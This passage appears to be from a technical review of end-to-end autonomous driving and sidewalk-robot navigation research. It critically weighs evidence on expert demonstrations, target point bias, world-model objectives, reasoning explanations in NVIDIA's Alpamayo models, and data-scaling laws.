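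Some of these gains are more certain than others. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the first two gains on Longest6 v2 are about four times their standard errors. The third, 1.43 points for the extra target points, is smaller than its standard error of about 1.7, so it could be noise. On Bench2Drive the same change added 2.03 points with a standard error below 0.4, so that gain is unlikely to be noise. However, three seeds is a small sample, and each network drove each benchmark only once, so the spread combines random variation from training and from the simulator.

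The LEAD expert also drives more cautiously, so the first gain does not come only from hiding things from the expert. Caution might help even a student with perfect vision. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) studied such a student, which receives the exact positions of objects instead of images. It still sideswiped obstacles, because PDM-Lite, the expert it copied, passes them so closely that a small copying error causes a collision. It also had other faults that better sensors would not fix. When the researchers rotated the car by 10 to 15 degrees in front of an obstacle, the student predicted a normal driving speed, which would have taken it straight into oncoming traffic, because the expert in its training data had only ever pulled out when the road was clear.

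### Target point bias

Target points are meant to show the network which way to go. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) found that networks also use them to correct their steering. The points lie in the center of the lane and the expert always drives through them, so a car that has drifted can get back into its lane by aiming at the nearest one. This limits compounding error. In their tests, the same network completed 84% of its routes on average with target points and 56% with plain commands such as "turn right".

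The shortcut is dangerous when the next point is far away. If that point lies beyond a bend, the car may head straight for it and cut into the opposing lane, a behavior called target point bias. Jaeger and colleagues traced it partly to a design that averaged the whole map of scene features into one vector, which discarded much of the information about where things were. A transformer decoder that kept the positions raised route completion from 84% to 93% and roughly halved collisions with fixed objects.

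TFv5 already has such a decoder, and Nguyen and colleagues found that the bias persists. The planned path degraded badly when the target point was distant or oddly placed, for instance behind the car in a roundabout. The car also swerved toward target points in the next lane, regardless of traffic.

They blame the last stage of the planner. In TFv5, six attention layers first combine the planned path with the scene. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) with only 64 hidden units then refines the path, and its starting state comes from the target point. The target point therefore enters late and through a small network, where scene information has little chance to outweigh it. TFv5 also predicts speed without using the target point, so once the car has left its route, it can steer hard toward the point at a speed that doesn't suit the turn.

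Nguyen and colleagues removed the GRU and fed the target point to the planner alongside the scene features. The resulting design, TransFuser v6 (TFv6), gained 6.65 points on Longest6 v2. Added capacity is unlikely to explain the gain, because the change removed a component. They then made two more model-centric changes, supplying the previous, current and next target points together and letting the car come closer to each point before switching to the next.

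The case for blaming the model is that the failures also occurred in clear weather, on open roads with little traffic, where the scene was easy to perceive and the expert's example was unambiguous. This is good evidence that confusing demonstrations didn't cause the failures, but weaker evidence that missing demonstrations didn't. The network could learn to aim at target points only because the expert's path repeatedly led through them, and Nguyen and colleagues note that training contained only on-route driving. The experiment shows that changing the network reduces the bias toward target points, but recordings with misplaced target points, or with recoveries that rejoined the lane somewhere else, might also have reduced it with the GRU still in place.

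The repair also makes TFv6 leave its route more often than its predecessor, because it no longer snaps back to the target points. Holtz and colleagues use plain commands in their planner, which sometimes ignores an instruction to change lanes and takes the wrong exit. They suggest adding target points but warn that this would make the car depend more on precise map positions.

### The combination that is missing

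Nguyen and colleagues report results for three of the four possible combinations of two demonstration sets and two networks. They omit the new network trained on the old demonstrations. Without that result, the share of the improvement credited to the demonstrations or the network depends on which was changed first.

In the order the team chose, improving the demonstrations added 11.54 points to the Longest6 v2 score, and changing the network then added 8.08. Had they changed the network first, that would have added x − 22.51 points and the demonstrations 42.13 − x, where x is the missing score for the changed network with the original demonstrations. Both orders give the same split only if x is 30.59. If x were 35, the network would add 12.5 points and the demonstrations 7.1, which reverses the ranking. If x were 25, the demonstrations would add 17.1 of the 19.6 points.

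Two earlier results give some idea of x, but they disagree. Zimmerlin and colleagues gave TFv5 a second target point while training it on demonstrations from PDM-Lite, and its driving score on 400 short routes fell from 85 to 82. Extra target points may therefore be useless until something else changes. But TFv5 still had its GRU, so either the network or the demonstrations could have been the obstacle. The result also seems to come from a single training run.

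*PlanT 2.0* reports a more encouraging result for the new network. Gerstenecker and colleagues trained several planner designs on PDM-Lite demonstrations and compared their normalized driving scores, which adjust the infraction penalty for distance. For a planner that outputs a path and a speed, as TFv5 does, replacing a GRU similar to TFv5's with a linear layer raised the score from 10.2 ± 4.3 to 21.3 ± 8.3. But an older GRU design scored 21.8 in the same comparison, so recurrence itself wasn't the problem. Their student also had exact object positions, which removes most of the mismatch that LEAD's demonstrations address. Removing the GRU would probably have helped on the old data too, but the size of that gain is unknown.

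### More hours, more sensors

For the final system, Nguyen and colleagues made several changes at once instead of one at a time. They trained TFv6 on 73 hours of LEAD driving, with more varied towns, weather and scenarios. They also widened the camera view from 110 to 140 degrees and added radar. TFv6 scored 62 on Longest6 v2 and 95.2 on Bench2Drive. It completed 86.8% of Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, compared with 67.3% for TFv5.

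On Longest6 v2, this last step added about 20 points, as much as all the controlled changes together, and the paper cannot show how much of that came from the additional driving. Extra sensors and a larger image encoder clearly matter. With the 73-hour dataset and a smaller encoder, a camera-only version scored 43, and a version that also used lidar and radar scored 54. A larger encoder raised the score of the 140-degree version from 57 to 62. According to the code release, kesai-labs' *LEAD* (2025), the published results used hand-written aids, including a position filter and a stop-sign rule, though the developers expect similar scores without them.

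Holtz and colleagues measured the effect of data quantity more cleanly. They trained one network on demonstrations from PDM-Lite, then added 8,000 more scenarios. The Bench2Drive score rose from 80.6 to 88.1, several times TFv5's gain on that benchmark from better-matched demonstrations. Their network started from a lower score and had more room to improve, but it could evidently still learn from more ordinary PDM-Lite driving.

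Some failures needed more than one remedy. The *LEAD* project page reports Bench2Drive results by skill. Between TFv5 and TFv6, success at overtaking rose from 58% to 98%, while success at giving way stayed at 40%. Giving way includes making room for an emergency vehicle coming from behind, which Zimmerlin and colleagues had already concluded TFv5 could not do without a rear camera. Holtz and colleagues' car has cameras all around, but it learned to yield only after they enlarged the dataset, so here the rear camera was necessary but not sufficient.

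The gains shrink in a town the model hasn't trained on. Longest6 v2 and Bench2Drive use towns that also appear in training, but the Town13 benchmark can be run with its town held out. On its 12-kilometer routes, TFv6 had a normalized driving score of 14.65 when its training included Town13 and 4.04 when it did not. TFv5 scored 2.12 in the held-out test and PDM-Lite 58.5. The paper describes the improvement in the plain driving score as "more than doubling" the old one, but TFv6 still completes only 40% of the distance.

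Learned driving systems also struggle with new situations. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) pairs 100 ordinary CARLA routes with 100 altered copies that keep the same place and traffic but, for example, replace pedestrians with animals or block the road with hay bales. On the altered routes, the success rates of seven learned systems fell by 22.8% on average, while a version of the rule-based expert extended for these situations lost only 1.8%. When a wall blocked the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it, the four best systems went from nearly perfect scores to zero. One of them was TransFuser++, which could have detected the wall with its lidar. TFv6 was not among the seven, so it is unclear whether its gains on familiar hazards extend to these new ones.

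### Coverage with a compact policy

LEAD changed how the expert drove and kept map coverage constant. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, instead focused on which situations the demonstrations cover. Kieto kept the policy small, at 1.36 million parameters, so that the data would be the main variable.

The demonstrations went through three stages. About seven minutes of manual driving gave a policy that followed the road but collided in roughly one run in ten. Hours of broader recordings came next. In the third stage, a program went through the possible starting points on two maps, identified which turns each allowed, and had CARLA's autopilot drive for 30 seconds from a slightly shifted position. It kept a recording only after checking which turn the car had made. This produced 448 recordings totalling about 3.3 hours.

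Kieto reports that the final policy drove for hours without a collision, including on new routes, and could also drive in an unfamiliar town. These are the author's observations, without logged completion or collision rates, and there was no other traffic. The policy also receives 25 points spaced two meters apart along the center of the lane, computed from the car's true position. Jaeger and colleagues' networks gained a lot from far sparser points, so this input could explain much of the steady driving and the recoveries Kieto saw after large deviations.

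The three stages are not a controlled scaling study either, because quantity, coverage and the source of the driving changed together. The released material also includes no run from the first stage. Kieto proposes a controlled study that would train on 7 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour and 3.3 hours of the same kind of recording and measure the driving each time.

The program balanced its recordings by maneuver, but 89% of the short windows used for training still show straight driving, because even a recording of a turn consists mostly of the approach and the exit. Left turns make up 5.9% of the windows and right turns 4.7%, and the error on right turns is about twice the error on straight stretches. Other datasets balanced by number of trips could have the same imbalance.

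### What carries over to roads

Nguyen and colleagues also tested a camera-only model related to TFv6 on recordings from real cars. The NAVSIM benchmark scores four-second plans for safety and progress, and its second version adds views rendered from slightly different positions. Waymo's end-to-end benchmark uses human ratings to score five-second plans in rare, difficult scenes.

| | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2 | Waymo |
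|---|---|---|---|
| Network given only the car's own motion | 65.6 | 12.7 | 7.31 |
| Camera-only TFv6 | 85.4 | 28.3 | 7.51 |
| The same, with added CARLA data | 86.4 | 31.4 | 7.76 |
| Reference driver | 94.5 | 51.3 | 8.10 |

The gains from CARLA data are consistent but modest. They provide almost no evidence about the effect of better demonstrations, because the team used only the perception labels from CARLA, such as the positions of objects, and left out the expert's driving to avoid mixing its style with that of the human drivers. NAVSIM also supplies plain commands instead of target points, so it cannot be used to test the three-point input. None of these benchmarks is a full closed-loop test.

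The CARLA result shows that a mismatch between expert and student can greatly reduce driving performance, at least when the expert is a program with perfect information. Human drivers cannot see through parked vans or know another car's exact speed, so recordings of them should contain less of the fault that LEAD's new demonstrations corrected. But human drivers know where they are going, while a network has to get this from a command or a few map points. The way a network receives its route could therefore matter more on real roads than it did in CARLA, relative to the quality of the demonstrations.

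## Getting more from the same driving data: world models and reasoning models

The LEAD experiment changed what the network copied. Developers can also keep the same recordings and train the network to learn more from each one. Probably the best argument for this model-centric route is that large networks stop improving because they learn too little from recorded actions, so neither more hours of driving nor more parameters will help much until the training objective changes. A three-second path of six points is twelve numbers, while even a small camera image of 256 by 144 pixels contains 110,592 color values. The ratio exaggerates the gap because most of those values are sky and asphalt, but if training corrects only the path, the network gets hardly any feedback on the rest of what it saw, such as how fast a cyclist was moving.

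In *More Than Meets the Eye*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) used about 50,000 samples of real driving to train vision-language models, which are networks pretrained on images and text, to plan paths. A version given only text about the car's state, past motion and route planned as well as or better than one that also received camera images. This suggests that training a network to copy recorded paths doesn't force it to use camera images.

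### Predicting the next image

Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this with a world model in *DriveVLA-W0*. They started from two vision-language-action models, which are vision-language models adapted to output driving actions. One has 8 billion parameters and turns each image into a series of discrete codes. The other has 7 billion parameters and represents images as continuous features. Both learn to output the human driver's path from front-camera images, past actions and a route command.

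The team then added a second objective. The discrete model also has to predict the codes of the next image from earlier images and actions. The continuous model passes its features to an image generator, which has to produce the next frame. The total loss is

L = L_action + λ·L_image,

where λ is the weight given to errors in the predicted image. To predict the next frame well, a network has to represent how other cars are moving and how its own steering changes the view. The method needs no new labels, because the next frame is already in the recording. The car can also skip image prediction while driving, so it adds no delay. The change is therefore purely model-centric, and any gain belongs to the objective.

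Li and colleagues trained both models on 70,000, 700,000 and 70 million frames from a private dataset and tested them on 100 difficult scenarios. The table gives the average distance in meters between the planned and recorded paths over three seconds. It includes all four combinations of data and model, which the LEAD experiment did not.

| | 700,000 frames, actions only | 700,000 frames, actions and images | 70 million frames, actions only | 70 million frames, actions and images |
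|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete model | 1.54 | 1.60 | 1.48 | 1.06 |
| Continuous model | 1.42 | 1.34 | 1.11 | 1.06 |

In the discrete model, using a hundred times more data cut the error by 4%, while adding the image objective without the extra data raised it by 4%. Doing both cut the error by 32%. It makes little sense to attribute this gain to the data or the model separately, because neither change helped much alone.

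In the continuous model, by contrast, more data alone cut the error by 22%, and the image objective then removed only another four centimeters. On this measure, only the discrete model's results support the paper's conclusion that world models amplify the benefit of more data. In the continuous model, the benefit of the image objective shrank from 20% at 70,000 frames to 5% at 700,000 and 4% at 70 million. The objective looks better on collision rates, which it lowered by 20% in the discrete model and 16% in the continuous one at 70 million frames. At 700,000 frames, however, it raised the continuous model's rate by 11%. Some of these differences may be noise, because the paper used 100 test scenarios and did not report the spread between training runs.

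Part of the discrete model's gain may also come from correcting a weakness specific to that model. When both models were trained on 70 million frames with actions only, the continuous model's error was already 25% lower than the discrete model's, nearly matching the 29% reduction from adding the image objective.

Increasing model size alone did little. The team also trained two versions of a camera-only TransFuser, the older planner from which TransFuser++ descends, one with 50 million parameters and one with 7 billion. With 70 million frames of training data, the larger version had a 3% lower error but a 14% higher collision rate. This result fits the argument about thin supervision fairly well.

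### When the driving changes

A network with a lower average error isn't necessarily robust to distribution shift. The closest test of robustness in *DriveVLA-W0* uses two public datasets with similar images but different driving. nuPlan is large and varied, while NAVSIM concentrates on difficult maneuvers, so the right response in NAVSIM is more often a turn or a swerve. This difference is a label shift. The table compares the NAVSIM scores of networks trained only on NAVSIM with those of networks trained on nuPlan first.

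| | NAVSIM only | nuPlan, then NAVSIM |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser, 50 million parameters | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| TransFuser, 7 billion parameters | 77.9 | 71.6 |
| Discrete model, actions only | 68.7 | 62.2 |
| Discrete model, actions and images | 80.7 | 85.6 |
| Continuous model, actions only | 70.3 | 70.6 |
| Continuous model, actions and images | 83.9 | 85.3 |

More data worsened the results of two of the three large networks trained only on actions, which Li and colleagues attribute to overfitting to nuPlan's typical actions. The same extra data helped networks trained with the image objective. The discrete model achieved most of its gain from nuPlan without the recorded actions, reaching 84.1 after pretraining on the images alone.

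On the same data, the image-prediction objective added 12 and 14 points in the left column and 23 and 15 in the right. But the small TransFuser scored 79.2 and 83.6 without predicting any images, so on these datasets the objective mostly offset the disadvantage of using a huge network. On the private dataset, the two models with the objective had a clearer lead over the small TransFuser, with errors 8% and 23% lower at 700,000 frames and 16% lower at 70 million. The NAVSIM comparison is also a milder test than a shift in use, because every network was trained on NAVSIM first.

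The network doesn't drive in any of these tests, which matters because good NAVSIM scores can hide basic failures. In *LaWanle* (2026), Gao, Gao and colleagues found that four other models planned 86–95% of NAVSIM's turns successfully but completed only 9–68% of turns in closed-loop simulators, even under a more lenient rule.

*DriveVLA-W0* describes two kinds of failure. In one, the model was told to "go straight" at a Y-shaped junction, which matched neither branch, and it planned a path into the fork. NAVSIM's commands are limited to left, straight and right, so the model needed a more precise route input, as in the LEAD experiment. Predicting images better would not have helped.

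In the other case, the model turned left across oncoming traffic, and its predicted images had also left out the oncoming cars. Li and colleagues say the planner was therefore unaware of the conflict, but the model does not use its predicted images to plan. The missing cars are more likely a symptom of a poor internal description of the scene. The training objective may be partly to blame. A distant car fills very little of an image, so a network can predict nearly all of the next frame correctly and still miss a car that matters for the plan.

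### Labels that give reasons

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that writes a short explanation before it plans a path, for example that it will slow down because the car ahead is braking. It is built on Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA trained for physical tasks. A separate component, the action expert, turns the images, the car's motion and the explanation into a path covering about the next six seconds.

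The company had 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries and added explanations to 700,000 video segments. Human annotators first watched two seconds of video and listed what might affect the driver. They then watched the next six seconds, chose the driver's decision from a fixed set of options, and wrote a sentence linking it to causes they had listed. This order was meant to stop them from citing causes the driver could not yet have seen. OpenAI's GPT-5 and similar models produced most of the labels by a comparable procedure.

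The new labels bring knowledge from people and from another company's model to the same recordings. Adding them is a data-centric change, while having the network write an explanation and then use it is a model-centric one.

To separate the effect of the explanations from that of the extra training clips, NVIDIA trained copies of one base model on the same segments with different targets. The figures below are errors in meters over six seconds, for models with 0.5 or 3 billion parameters.

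| Training target | 0.5 billion, no route | 3 billion, no route | 0.5 billion, with route | 0.5 billion, with route, hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.971 | 0.976 | 0.834 | 0.994 |
| Simple actions and path | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.928 |
| Explanation and path | 0.955 | 0.908 | 0.794 | 0.868 |

Compared with training on paths alone, adding explanations cut the error by 2%, 7% and 5% in the first three columns and by 13% on the hard scenes. Every row uses the same extra clips, so they cannot explain the difference. The larger gain on hard scenes is the paper's best evidence that explanations help with the long tail.

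The middle row shows that much of the gain did not require explanations. Its labels are phrases such as "gentle decelerate", which NVIDIA's software computed from the recorded motion by fixed rules. They contain no new information about the scene, yet produced about half of the gain on hard scenes and over 70% of the gain in the 3-billion-parameter model. That part of the gain comes from the training objective, as in DriveVLA-W0. The rest may come from the causes named in the explanations or from extra computation. Writing the explanation takes 70 of the model's 99 milliseconds per plan, and the other models in the comparison don't get that time. The error is also measured on the best of six proposed paths, but a car can drive only one.

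### Closed-loop results

NVIDIA then ran the model in AlpaSim, its own simulator, which reconstructs scenes from real recordings. The test had 75 difficult 20-second scenarios.

| | Path only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which the car left the road | 17 ± 3% | 11 ± 2% |
| Scenarios with a close encounter | 4 ± 3% | 3 ± 2% |
| Kilometers between events | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
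| The same, without close encounters that others caused | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

The abstract reports these results as a 35% reduction in leaving the road and a 25% reduction in close encounters. The reduction in close encounters amounts to less than one scenario out of 75. The reduction in leaving the road is more convincing, at four or five scenarios, but the score that leaves out other drivers' mistakes did not change. NVIDIA also excluded events in which the car was more than four meters from the recorded path, because the rendered images become unreliable there. This exclusion is reasonable, but it removes some of the worst departures from the results.

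Changing the action decoder seems to have mattered more. With model size and training data fixed, NVIDIA replaced a decoder that outputs the path as a series of codes with one that uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion planning. Open-loop error fell by only 5%, while the last measure in the table rose from 0.59 ± 0.17 to 1.27 ± 0.34 kilometers. Flow matching is not always better, however. Li and colleagues found that it beat a code-by-code decoder on about 100,000 NAVSIM frames but had a third more collisions than that decoder on their 70 million frames.

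### Whether the explanation governs the driving

Learning to explain its decisions can improve a model's driving even if the explanations don't determine how it drives. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) points out that a driving score cannot separate the effect of the stated reasoning from that of other features learned along with it. When NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to reward only good explanations, their average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but agreement between explanation and path fell from 0.62 to 0.53, and the path error rose slightly. Adding a reward for agreement raised agreement to 0.85 and reduced the path error. However, NVIDIA used the same rule to reward agreement and to measure it.

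In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested the link between a model's explanation and its planned path. They edited the explanations of two released models, Alpamayo-R1 and the later Alpamayo-1.5, and had each model plan again from the same images. To account for sensitivity to wording, they subtracted the change in path caused by a paraphrase with the same meaning.

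Replacing the decision in Alpamayo-1.5's explanation with a contrary one moved the path by 0.64 meters on average and by 2.1 meters at its end. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 meters on average, and Manalu and colleagues conclude from the comparison that the explanation and the path are only weakly coupled. But blanking every camera is an extreme change to compare against, and two meters can put a car partly in the next lane. Most tellingly, deleting the explanation had hardly more effect than paraphrasing it. A true explanation therefore seems to add little to the information from the images and the car's motion, although a false one can mislead Alpamayo-1.5.

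They also checked whether the unedited explanations matched the paths. When Alpamayo-1.5 stated a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, and Alpamayo-R1's did in 59 of 121. Another model, AutoVLA, matched its statement in 187 of 202 scenes, although editing the content of its reasoning barely affected its path. The test may be somewhat unfair to the Alpamayo models because many of their statements concern small nudges around obstacles, and on a curving road, a car that nudges right can still end up to the left of where it started.

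*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found no link in one scene, where contradictory explanations left Alpamayo-1.5's path unchanged. One scene is weak evidence compared with the 349 driving events that Manalu and colleagues used. The broader test in *CausalDriveBench* used causal questions, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, compared with 70.6% for Cosmos-Reason-2, the general model it was matched with. Guessing would score 45.8%, so Alpamayo-1.5 may have partly lost the ability to answer in the required form. It still planned better than Cosmos-Reason-2, with an average error of 1.31 meters against 1.79. Across all 13 models tested, skill at answering the questions was practically unrelated to skill at planning.

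*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) provides some evidence that reasoning helps when camera images are degraded. Two NVIDIA employees added noise, simulated fog and lighting changes to Alpamayo-R1's camera images. The model's error was 11.8% lower on average, and lower in every condition tested, when it wrote explanations than when they cut it off after one token. But the model was trained to plan after writing an explanation, so the 11.8% may partly reflect the harm of interrupting it. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by training separate models with and without reasoning, and they found only minor differences in planning.

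Priyadershi and Frtunikj also found that when a disturbance changed the explanation, the path moved about five times as far as when the explanation stayed the same. A changed explanation could therefore serve as a warning even if explanations don't control the car, since a corrupted image can change both the explanation and the path.

If the weak link between explanation and path comes from the labels, a new network may not fix it. Annotators and language models write explanations after the drive, so they can only infer why the driver acted. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) proposes taking both the path and the explanation from a rule-based planner, which records the constraints and checks that produced the path. LEAD similarly designs the expert around what the student needs to learn.

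### Driving in other simulators

NVIDIA measured its closed-loop gain only in AlpaSim. Gao and colleagues had models drive 269 turns from AlpaSim and two other simulators built from real recordings, Odyssey and HUGSIM. Alpamayo-1.5 completed 66% of the turns in AlpaSim, but only 28% in Odyssey and 42% in HUGSIM, where it most often stalled. The recorded human drives passed 88–100%. Other models also did best in the simulator their developers had used, so the drop is not specific to reasoning models, but explanations did not prevent it, even on a task as ordinary as turning at a junction.

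In the same study, Gao and colleagues improved a model that does no verbal reasoning. They retrained 5% of the parameters in openpilot's lane-keeping model, which was not designed for such turns. Training on recorded drives raised its AlpaSim pass rate from 19% to 51%. DAgger, which adds corrected examples from situations the model itself gets into, raised it to 76%. The retrained model also passed 56% of the turns in Odyssey and 47% in HUGSIM, although it had not trained in either. Leaving out the examples from the model's own driving lowered the pass rates by 9 to 15 points.

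NVIDIA has since moved toward closed-loop training as well. Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* presents AlpaGym, a tool for reinforcement learning in simulation, alongside the newer Alpamayo 2 Super. NVIDIA trained that model on roughly 115,000 hours of driving, according to its *LLM Info*, which still lists the 2025 paper as the technical report for the Alpamayo line. If the new model drives better than Alpamayo-R1, the 2025 comparisons cannot separate the effect of the extra hours from that of the new training.

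## Sidewalk robots in four countries: variety of places against hours of data

Doubling a driving dataset usually adds new streets as well as more hours. NVIDIA's scaling curve could not separate the two effects, because each larger dataset also covered more places. *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Suomela, Takahata and colleagues, 2026) separated them by varying both the number of places in the training data and the hours from each place. The resulting models were tested on real sidewalk robots in four towns that were not in the data.

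### The robots and their task

The team started with about 8,000 hours of crowd-sourced driving, in which people steered small wheeled robots remotely. After cleaning the data, they kept 4,565 hours, or 57%. They grouped these into 161 places in 35 countries, an average of 28 hours per place. The places include city streets, suburbs, parks, campuses and countryside.

The cleaned recordings are still noisy because the robots have cheap sensors and their recorded headings are unreliable. Heading errors matter because the task is point-goal navigation, in which the robot gets the coordinates of a point and has to drive there using its camera, with no map and no memory of where it has been. If its recorded heading is wrong by 30 degrees, a goal 20 meters straight ahead appears to lie 10 meters to one side. The training data then show people correctly driving straight ahead when the goal appears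 to be off to the right.

The study's main policy is simple and learns by imitation. Theia, an image encoder that other researchers had pretrained for robot learning, turns the latest camera image into a list of features. The policy combines these with features that describe the goal and passes them through a multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network, which outputs the next several actions.

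According to Suomela and colleagues' project page, the test towns were Wuhan in China, Kisumu in Kenya, Port Louis in Mauritius and Selebi-Phikwe in Botswana. The routes had 30 segments in total, and each policy drove each segment three times, for 90 runs per policy. The robots drove 125 km autonomously across the whole study. They carried no computer able to run the policy, so they streamed their camera images to a remote desktop computer and received commands back over 4G.

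This is a closed-loop test in the real world, which none of the scaling studies at NVIDIA, Waymo or Li Auto included. A bad result therefore can't be blamed on differences between rendered and real images, or on simulated pedestrians that fail to react.

### What local demonstrations add

A company that wants to run robots in a new town could first record some driving there or rely on data from other places. Suomela and colleagues compared these options, and a combination of both, by counting how often someone had to intervene.

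| Training data | Interventions per 100 m |
|---|---|
| The large dataset, with nothing from the test towns | 0.86 |
| The large dataset plus driving from the test towns | 0.67 |
| Only driving from the town in question | 1.86 |

The first policy is zero-shot, meaning the team used it in a new place without further training there. It needed less than half as many interventions as the local policies and, unlike them, avoided obstacles and stopped for pedestrians. The local policies had far less data, and from only one place, so this comparison alone doesn't show whether they did worse because they lacked hours or variety.

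The paper describes the gap between the first two rows as small, which understates it a little. The zero-shot policy needed 28% more interventions, so local driving removed 22% of them. The scaling formula that the team fitted later suggests that a 22% cut would otherwise take roughly three times as many training places, although the formula concerns failed segments, not interventions. For a company with plans for two or three towns, recording in those towns is surely cheaper, but variety is more useful when the robots may be sent anywhere.

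The zero-shot policy failed most often by leaving the route, for example by taking a wrong turn at a junction or failing to turn around when the next goal lay behind it. Suomela and colleagues suspect two causes. The first is the unreliable orientation in the training data, which better data could fix. The second is the task itself, because a robot that knows only the direction of a point cannot plan a detour or recognize a dead end before entering it. More recordings or a larger network wouldn't help much with the second cause without a map or a memory, which the robot's designers chose to leave out.

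### More places or more hours

For the main experiment, the team trained 21 copies of the simple policy on different selections from 3,600 hours of driving. They varied the number of places and the hours from each place separately, whereas most studies vary them together. The network did not change, so the experiment is purely data-centric.

In one series, the total stayed at 128 hours while the number of places grew, so each place contributed less. The 128 hours could be split into 16 hours from each of eight places, for example, or two hours from each of 64. Success rose with the number of places. In a second series, each place contributed 16 hours, so the total grew as well, and success rose again. The remaining comparisons added hours from the same places, which had a negligible effect.

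More driving in one place seems to have stopped helping by two hours, the low end of the range the team tested. If so, two hours from each of the 161 places, 322 hours in total, would do about as well as the full 4,565, and about 93% of the cleaned dataset may be surplus. This is a much stronger claim than the driving studies support, since NVIDIA's curve flattened after thousands of hours.

That figure is uncertain because a success rate near 50% over 90 runs has a standard error of up to about five percentage points. The test could easily miss a gain of two or three points from more hours of data. Extra hours in one place might also teach a robot that place thoroughly, but the experiment couldn't measure this because all the test towns were new.

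The result could also depend on the network. Theia had already learned general visual features from other images, so the policy did not have to learn them from sidewalk recordings. A policy trained from scratch might need far more than two hours per place. A network with more capacity might also learn something from the twentieth hour that a multilayer perceptron cannot represent. Holtz and colleagues found such a difference between two planners in the CARLA simulator, where one kept improving on scenes that no longer helped the other.

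### What a place contains

Suomela and colleagues use the number of places as a proxy for diversity. A new place changes the buildings and pavements, but also the layouts, maneuvers and route structure, and probably the human drivers. The experiment shows that these changes are valuable together, but not which of them matter. If most of the value lies in the maneuvers, a team could record more junctions in one city instead of traveling to others.

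Places also differ in quality, so a small dataset can suffer from an unlucky selection. The policies trained on eight places fell below the trend because they got stuck spinning on the spot in Kisumu. The fault disappeared when the team added more places. Each larger selection included the smaller ones, so the same eight places were still in the data, and the new recordings must have outweighed whatever had caused the spinning. This nesting also means that the curve reflects only one order of adding places, and another order would have put the dips and rises elsewhere.

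### The price of halving failures

The team fitted a power law to the share of segments that a policy failed:

failure rate = β·X^(−0.229),

where X is the number of training places and β is a constant. Doubling X multiplies the failure rate by 2^(−0.229), or 0.853, which is a cut of about 15%. β drops out of that calculation, so the cut is the same at every size.

Halving the failure rate takes about 21 times as many places (2^(1/0.229)). Failures were still falling at 64 places, the largest number in this part of the study. Halving them from there would take about 1,300 places, eight times as many as the whole dataset contains. Cutting them by 90% from the same starting point would take about 1.5 million places, or 23,000 times as many.

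| Places multiplied by | Reduction in failures under the fitted law |
|---|---|
| 2 | 15% |
| 4 | 27% |
| 8 | 38% |
| 21 | 50% |
| 23,000 | 90% |

So even the most effective kind of data in this study is a slow way to make a robot reliable. These figures may also be optimistic, because the formula has no constant for errors that more data cannot remove. NVIDIA's formula for driving hours includes one, and sidewalk robots must have a similar limit if some failures come from GPS errors, a dropped 4G connection or goals behind a wall. With only a handful of points up to 64 places, a curve with that constant could look much the same as one without it.

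*Image2Sim* (2026) reports a steeper improvement in simulation, for agents that follow written directions through scenes generated by a neural network. Their success rate rose from 46.1% to 66.3% as the training set grew to 10 million samples, with no sign of levelling off. The paper presents it as a strength that the numbers of scenes, paths, images and instructions all grew together. That may help in building a good agent, but it makes it impossible to tell from this result whether the improvement came from more scenes or more samples.

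### Why the simplest policy did best

Suomela and colleagues then kept the data fixed and varied the network instead. Every policy trained on the same 1,024 hours from 32 places and drove the same test segments three times.

The main policy learns by regression. It outputs a single sequence of actions, and training reduces the distance between that sequence and the human's. The team compared it with a diffusion policy and a flow-matching policy, which share a structure but have different training objectives. They also trained their own versions of two published navigation networks, ViNT and NoMaD. ViNT uses a transformer to process the six latest images and learns by regression. NoMaD shares most of ViNT's structure but produces actions by diffusion.

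The simple regression policies had the highest average success rate, but the differences were small and the order changed from town to town. Given the margin of error on 90 runs, the exact ranking is not very reliable. The more elaborate designs brought no visible advantage, although each needs more computation or tuning.

The suggested explanation is noise in the human drivers' steering. Suppose drivers on a straight path steer up to 10 degrees to either side of the right direction, partly from carelessness and partly because of connection delay. A regression policy tends toward the middle of these actions, so most of the errors cancel. A diffusion policy learns the whole spread and samples from it, so it will sometimes steer 10 degrees off, as the drivers did.

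Averaging does harm when some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right. This is probably why the diffusion planner did better in Holtz and colleagues' experiment, where a program supplied clean demonstrations. If so, the best design would depend on whether the variation in the data comes mostly from real choices or from mistakes. That is plausible, but neither team tested it directly. A direct test would train both networks on clean and noisy versions of the same driving.

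ViNT needs a different explanation, since it also learns by regression. It resembles the main policy except that it uses past images. Suomela and colleagues observed that it seemed to rely too much on the similarity between consecutive images, which made it slow to react to obstacles. NVIDIA's team left past motion out of its driving network to avoid the same problem. When Bohm, Rahman and colleagues (2026) adapted large pretrained models to robot navigation, a short history of images improved the scores on recorded data, so an open-loop test would have favored it. But it brought no benefit when the robots drove through parking lots, a chemical yard and a warehouse.

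The 4G connection may also have contributed to ViNT's poor result on the sidewalk robots. When images arrive at irregular intervals, six consecutive images can span half a second or two seconds, and a network trained to infer motion from them will misjudge it. A robot with its own computer would not have this problem. The result may therefore reflect the hardware more than the value of memory, and it would be a mistake to generalize from it to cars.

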